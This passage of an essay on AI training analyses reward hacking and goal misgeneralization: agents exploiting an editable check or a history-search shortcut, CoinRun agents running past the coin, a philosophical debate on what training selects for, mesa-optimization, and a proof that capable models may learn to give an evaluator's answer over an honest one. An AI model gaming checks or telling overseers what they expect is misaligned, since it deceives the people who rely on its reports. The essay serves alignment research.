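The agents did slightly worse with the shortcut available, by 4 tasks for one version and 15 for the other, though some of that difference could be chance. Song and colleagues found history searches in 51 tasks for the first version and 28 for the second. The agents solved about 57% of those tasks, no better than their overall rates. Song and colleagues' explanation is that the agents did not know how to use the history because they had never benefited from it in training. The histories may also not have contained the fixes. The experiment did not include an agent trained with the commands available, so it can't show whether such an agent would have learned to copy.

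Estimating how often models learn to exploit foreseen proxies requires results like these as much as the dramatic ones. A designer who saw the editable check in *Countdown-Code* and gave each of the eight models a 90% chance of learning to exploit it from reinforcement learning alone would have expected about seven to do so, but two did. The same forecast would have been much more accurate after fine-tuning on the contaminated examples. An estimate based only on the existence of a loophole leaves out the model, its earlier training and the number of problems on which the same trick works.

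The published experiments can't give an overall rate either, because researchers often chose setups that produce the failure, as they did with CoinRun. The MATS team chose its loophole partly because the model hardly ever used it before training and reliably learned to use it during training. EleutherAI continued with GPT-OSS after Qwen 3 mostly failed to learn the foreseen exploits. If it had published only the later GPT-OSS work, readers would not have known about the Qwen runs.

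## Does a designer's knowledge change what is selected?

Two teams that run the same code on the same levels get the same updates, whatever the teams predicted. Someone could accept this and still think that the designers' intentions help determine what training selected for. CoinRun's designers rewarded reaching the coin because they wanted an agent that would reach it. Perhaps, then, training selected for reaching the coin, and running to the right was only a by-product. Philosophers of biology have debated nearly the same question about what determines which of two traits natural selection favored when the traits always occur together.

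### The toy that sorts balls by size

The philosopher Elliott Sober drew the distinction central to this argument in *The Nature of Selection* (1984) and returned to it in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws* (2010). His example is a toy containing red, yellow and green balls, of which the red are the largest and the green the smallest. The toy also contains a stack of disks with holes that get smaller toward the bottom. When someone shakes the toy, the green balls fall to the bottom and the others get stuck higher up.

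The balls at the bottom are all green and all small, but they got through the holes because of their size, not their color. In Sober's terms, there was selection *of* green balls and selection *for* small size. The definition for living things is similar. There is selection for a trait in a population if and only if having the trait causes organisms in that population to reproduce more successfully. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, and both traits spread together, although presumably only the pumping helped animals survive.

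When training makes a proxy more likely, there is selection *of* the proxy. Whether there is also selection *for* the proxy depends on what caused the increase.

### Fodor's argument about breeders

Jerry Fodor, a philosopher of mind, argued in *Against Darwinism* (2008) that a plant breeder's selection can support this distinction but natural selection cannot. Fodor imagines a grandmother who grows zinnias to sell. The plants that fetch the best prices happen to have elaborate roots, but she is selecting for price because that is what she has in mind, and she may know nothing about roots. If plants with short roots began to sell better, she would keep those instead.

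Nobody has anything in mind when natural selection works on frogs. Suppose that nearly every black speck near a pond is a fly. A frog that snaps at flies and a frog that snaps at black specks will then eat equally well, and the difference would matter only if the specks were usually something else, such as pellets. Fodor's argument has four steps:

1. To explain why organisms have a trait, the theory of natural selection has to be able to say that there was selection for that trait.
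2. If two traits always occur together, this claim depends on what would have happened had they come apart.
3. Only the intentions of whoever is selecting, or general laws about which traits win, could settle what would have happened.
4. Natural selection has no intentions, and such laws probably don't exist, because the value of a trait depends so heavily on circumstances. Being green helps an animal hide only if its background is green too.

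Fodor concluded that the theory of natural selection can't explain why organisms have the traits they have. He and the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini expanded the argument into a book, *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010), which most reviewers attacked.

Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini accept that one of two linked traits may help an organism reproduce while the other is a free rider, and that scientists can often find out which is which. Many reviewers took the book to deny that there is any fact about which trait helps, a view the two called preposterous in replies written for the paperback edition. They argue that natural selection responds only to the correlation between a trait and reproductive success, which is identical for two traits that always occur together.

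### Causes can do the work of intentions

Sober mainly objects that the third step leaves out ordinary causes. If somebody fell because they slipped on a banana peel, then, barring complications, they wouldn't have fallen without slipping. This is true even if nobody intended the fall. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini themselves accept that mud can explain Napoleon's defeat at Waterloo even if there are no laws about mud. Sober asks why a claim about selection for a trait should need more than that.

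Sober also rejects the fourth step. The gravitational force on the Earth depends on the Sun, the Moon and everything else, yet there are laws of gravity. Biology has comparable generalizations, such as Ronald Fisher's model of sex ratios. If mating is random and sons and daughters take equal resources to raise, a surplus of males creates selection for producing daughters. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini answer that the law of gravity needs only masses and distances, while a law of fitness would need a separate entry for each kind of creature and each kind of environment. This may be a fair point about a universal law of fitness, but Fisher's model covers only sex ratios.

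The philosophers Ned Block and Philip Kitcher also held that causation alone distinguishes the trait being selected for from the traits that accompany it. If a moth's dark color helps it reproduce, there is selection for dark color, and no extra mechanism has to pick the color out.

Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini thought this made the theory empty. If "selected for" just means "causes reproductive success," then saying that a trait was selected for because it causes reproductive success is like saying that John is unmarried because he is a bachelor. Sober accepts the definition but denies that the theory is missing anything. This seems right, because biologists mainly want to explain why a trait is common now, and the trait's effects on earlier generations, together with inheritance, explain that without circularity.

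On the causal view, researchers can also test which of two linked traits matters by separating them. Geneticists, for example, can disable one of two linked genes, then the other, then both. In principle, a researcher could muffle a heart while letting it pump, or stop the pumping and keep the noise. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini agree that scientists can do this but object that natural selection can't. Sober replies that such experiments reveal causes in a mindless process, which doesn't need to run experiments itself.

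Breeders are a weaker contrast with nature than Fodor suggests. According to Harnad's *On Fodor on Darwin on Evolution*, Fodor's point was that we can ask breeders which trait they were selecting for. But Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini also mention that animals bred for wool, milk or muscle came with curly tails, floppy ears and patchy coats. The breeders could tell us they didn't want these traits, but the animals developed them anyway. In an even clearer example from the historian of science Robert Richards, hospitals and farms that overuse antibiotics breed resistant bacteria without intending to.

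### Was moving right selected for?

Neither Sober nor Fodor was discussing trained game agents, so what follows applies their views to a new case. Fodor did remark in a note, though, that the question of what evolution selects for is much like the question of what a reward reinforces.

CoinRun had designers with intentions, which Fodor found missing in nature, and its two teams of designers wanted different things. OpenAI trained its agent to collect coins, while Koch and Langosco's team hoped to see an agent run past them. By the breeder standard, OpenAI selected for reaching the coin, and the other team was arguably selecting for the shortcut. That may fairly describe what the two teams were trying to do, but both agents ran to the right despite these different aims.

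A designer's intention has less influence here than Granny's because Granny inspects the plants and chooses among them, whereas in training the reward function determines what is selected. The function would have rewarded reaching the coin wherever it was, but the coin was always in the same place, so this never affected an update. Granny would have the same problem if every zinnia on the market had elaborate roots, because her willingness to keep short-rooted plants would have no effect until she found one.

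A designer's intention starts to affect what is selected when it leads the designer to change the levels, the reward, the starting model or the instructions. For example, the Qwen Team's successive guards against leaked bug fixes changed what agents could reach and how their actions were rewarded.

The reward function also shows what the reward responds to, so we don't need to ask the designer. Fodor answered the toy example by saying that the toy's structure shows what it sorts for, so we don't need a law of selection. Sober (2008) thought that causal facts could do the same for natural selection. Whether or not he was right, a training environment is a program that people can read. CoinRun's program gives a reward when the character touches the coin, regardless of what the designers hoped for.

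By Sober's definition, there was selection for moving right, because it caused the reward in the training levels. Moving right brought the character to the coin, and a character held at the left edge would have earned nothing. Moving right was therefore not a free rider like the color of the green balls, which doesn't help them through a hole.

The wall at the end of the level is a better match for the color green, because it was always near the coin but being next to it did nothing to earn the reward. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic relied on the wall and the actor did not. This may be partly because the critic can predict reward from a reliable correlate, while the actor's training favors actions that bring the reward about.

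Sober's test can give two correct results that seem to conflict, depending on what the experimenter changes. Stopping the character from moving right in an ordinary training level removes the reward, so moving right was a cause of the reward. Moving the coin often makes running right useless, so running right caused the reward only by leading to the coin. The first result concerns the levels where selection took place, and the second concerns levels the agent never saw in training. Similarly, being green can help an insect on green leaves even though it would be fatal on bare soil.

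Neither view is therefore enough for a designer. A follower of Fodor has to accept that the intention behind a reward does not determine what the agent learns, and a follower of Sober has to accept that causal facts about the training levels alone do not determine it either. In those levels, heading for the coin would have caused the reward just as the learned strategy did, so there was selection for both strategies over moving aimlessly. Which one the agent learned had to depend on the learning system's starting probabilities and inductive bias.

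### Comparing training with evolution

Some alignment researchers use evolution as evidence about what training will produce. Evolution favors organisms that leave many descendants, yet people tend to care more about food or love than about having as many children as possible. Langosco and colleagues give this example to explain why they expected agents to learn proxies. They credit earlier researchers with the same comparison, and with the finding that an agent with limited experience or computing power often gets more of the true reward by training on a proxy.

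Hubinger and four colleagues went further in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), arguing that training may produce a model that carries out its own search for good outcomes, and that this search may aim at something other than the training objective. Such a search is called *mesa-optimization*. On this view, evolution had one objective and produced planners with others.

Steven Byrnes and Quintin Pope, who write about AI alignment, think the comparison between evolution and AI training is misleading. Byrnes emphasizes that evolution had to find the brain's learning algorithm by trial and error, whereas programmers write the learning algorithms of AI systems. Pope emphasizes that evolution acts on genes, which shape how a brain learns but don't contain what it learns in a lifetime, whereas training adjusts the network's weights directly. Developers can also see much of what happens during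 training and correct it.

Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini complain that natural selection can't look inside an organism, run experiments, form theories or consult a builder's intentions. AI developers can do all of these things. OpenAI's researchers looked inside the network that played CoinRun, and Koch and Langosco's team experimented by moving the coin.

But a gradient update can't do any of them. Like natural selection, it responds only to what happened in the attempts it processes. The dispute therefore depends partly on what each side is comparing with evolution. The comparison is reasonable for the update rule, but much less so for a whole development project in which people watch the results and change the setup.

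The update rule also differs from evolution, and the difference isn't always reassuring. In the simplest textbook model of natural selection, two types that reproduce equally well keep the same ratio. If the three strategies in the toy version of the coin game followed that model, "go right" and "go to the coin" would start at 20% and 5% and end at 80% and 20%, once flailing had died out. Under the policy gradient, the ratio between them grew from 4 to 1 to about 28 to 1 in two updates, so training locked in an early habit more strongly than the evolutionary model would.

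The CoinRun result holds whether or not evolution tells us anything about AI. The agent had a correct reward and still ran past the coin. The result doesn't confirm Hubinger and colleagues' stronger claim, however. Langosco and colleagues point out that their experiments don't demonstrate mesa-optimization, and that goal misgeneralization can happen without it.

### When two goals fit the same training

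Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, reached a similar worry by proof, without relying on evolution. They call training *ambiguous* between two goals when exactly the same policies are best for both under every training condition. In slightly simplified notation, goal-environment ambiguity means

$$\Pi^*_\sigma(U)=\Pi^*_\sigma(\tilde U)\quad\text{for every }\sigma\in\mathcal S.$$

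- $\mathcal S$ is the set of conditions that training covers, and $\sigma$ is one of them.
- $U$ is the training objective, such as reaching the coin.
- $\tilde U$ is some other goal, such as reaching the end of the level.
- $\Pi^*_\sigma(U)$ is the set of policies that do best at $U$ under condition $\sigma$.

The goal $\tilde U$ *substantially diverges* from $U$ if, under some condition, every policy that is best for $\tilde U$ does very badly at $U$. Friedl and colleagues' Lemma 1 concerns a training method that may produce any agent that does as well as possible under the training conditions. If training is ambiguous between $U$ and a substantially divergent goal $\tilde U$, this method may produce an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal under new conditions. An agent that always pursues $\tilde U$ does perfectly in training, so nothing in the method rules it out.

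They define a training strategy as an objective, a procedure for choosing training conditions and collecting data, and an algorithm that starts from some initial agent. The designers' beliefs are not a separate component, so the lemma applies equally whether or not the designers have noticed the ambiguity, until someone changes one of those three components.

Even if the lemma supports the comparison with evolution, it establishes only a possibility. Real training methods favor some successful agents over others, and a method's inductive bias might favor the intended goal. The lemma gives no probability for either outcome. Developers can also remove the ambiguity on purpose, which evolution cannot do. In principle, a few levels with the coin moved are enough, because the best policy for getting the coin then differs from the best policy for reaching the end of the level.

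Removing the ambiguity may not be enough in practice. In the corner maze, moving the cheese in 1% of the levels removed the ambiguity, but the failure persisted. Friedl and colleagues' lemma assumes an agent that is optimal under the training conditions, and real training often falls short of that. Developers who rely on being able to correct their systems have to deal with both the ambiguity and the imperfect training.

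Designers sometimes can't build the counterexample they need. Friedl and colleagues mainly study how to train an AI system to answer questions honestly, including questions whose answers the developers can't check. In one of their examples, a model learns to judge whether code is correct from a human engineer's labels. It could learn to predict whether the code works or what the engineer will say. If the engineer is always right in training, both goals fit the labels.

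A developer who fully understands this problem may still be unable to fix it with more labels. Telling the two goals apart requires code with a flaw the engineer misses, but the engineer would label that code correct and so reward the wrong goal. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes the agent can learn to predict, every agent that is fully capable at the training objective will give the evaluator's answer instead of an honest one. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, the same outcome remains possible.

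Developers can partly get around this by planting flaws themselves, because they then know the right label. This doesn't help with kinds of flaws that nobody knows how to plant or detect. The impossibility result covers training that depends only on the agent's behavior, and Friedl and colleagues suggest looking for feedback from inside the model instead.
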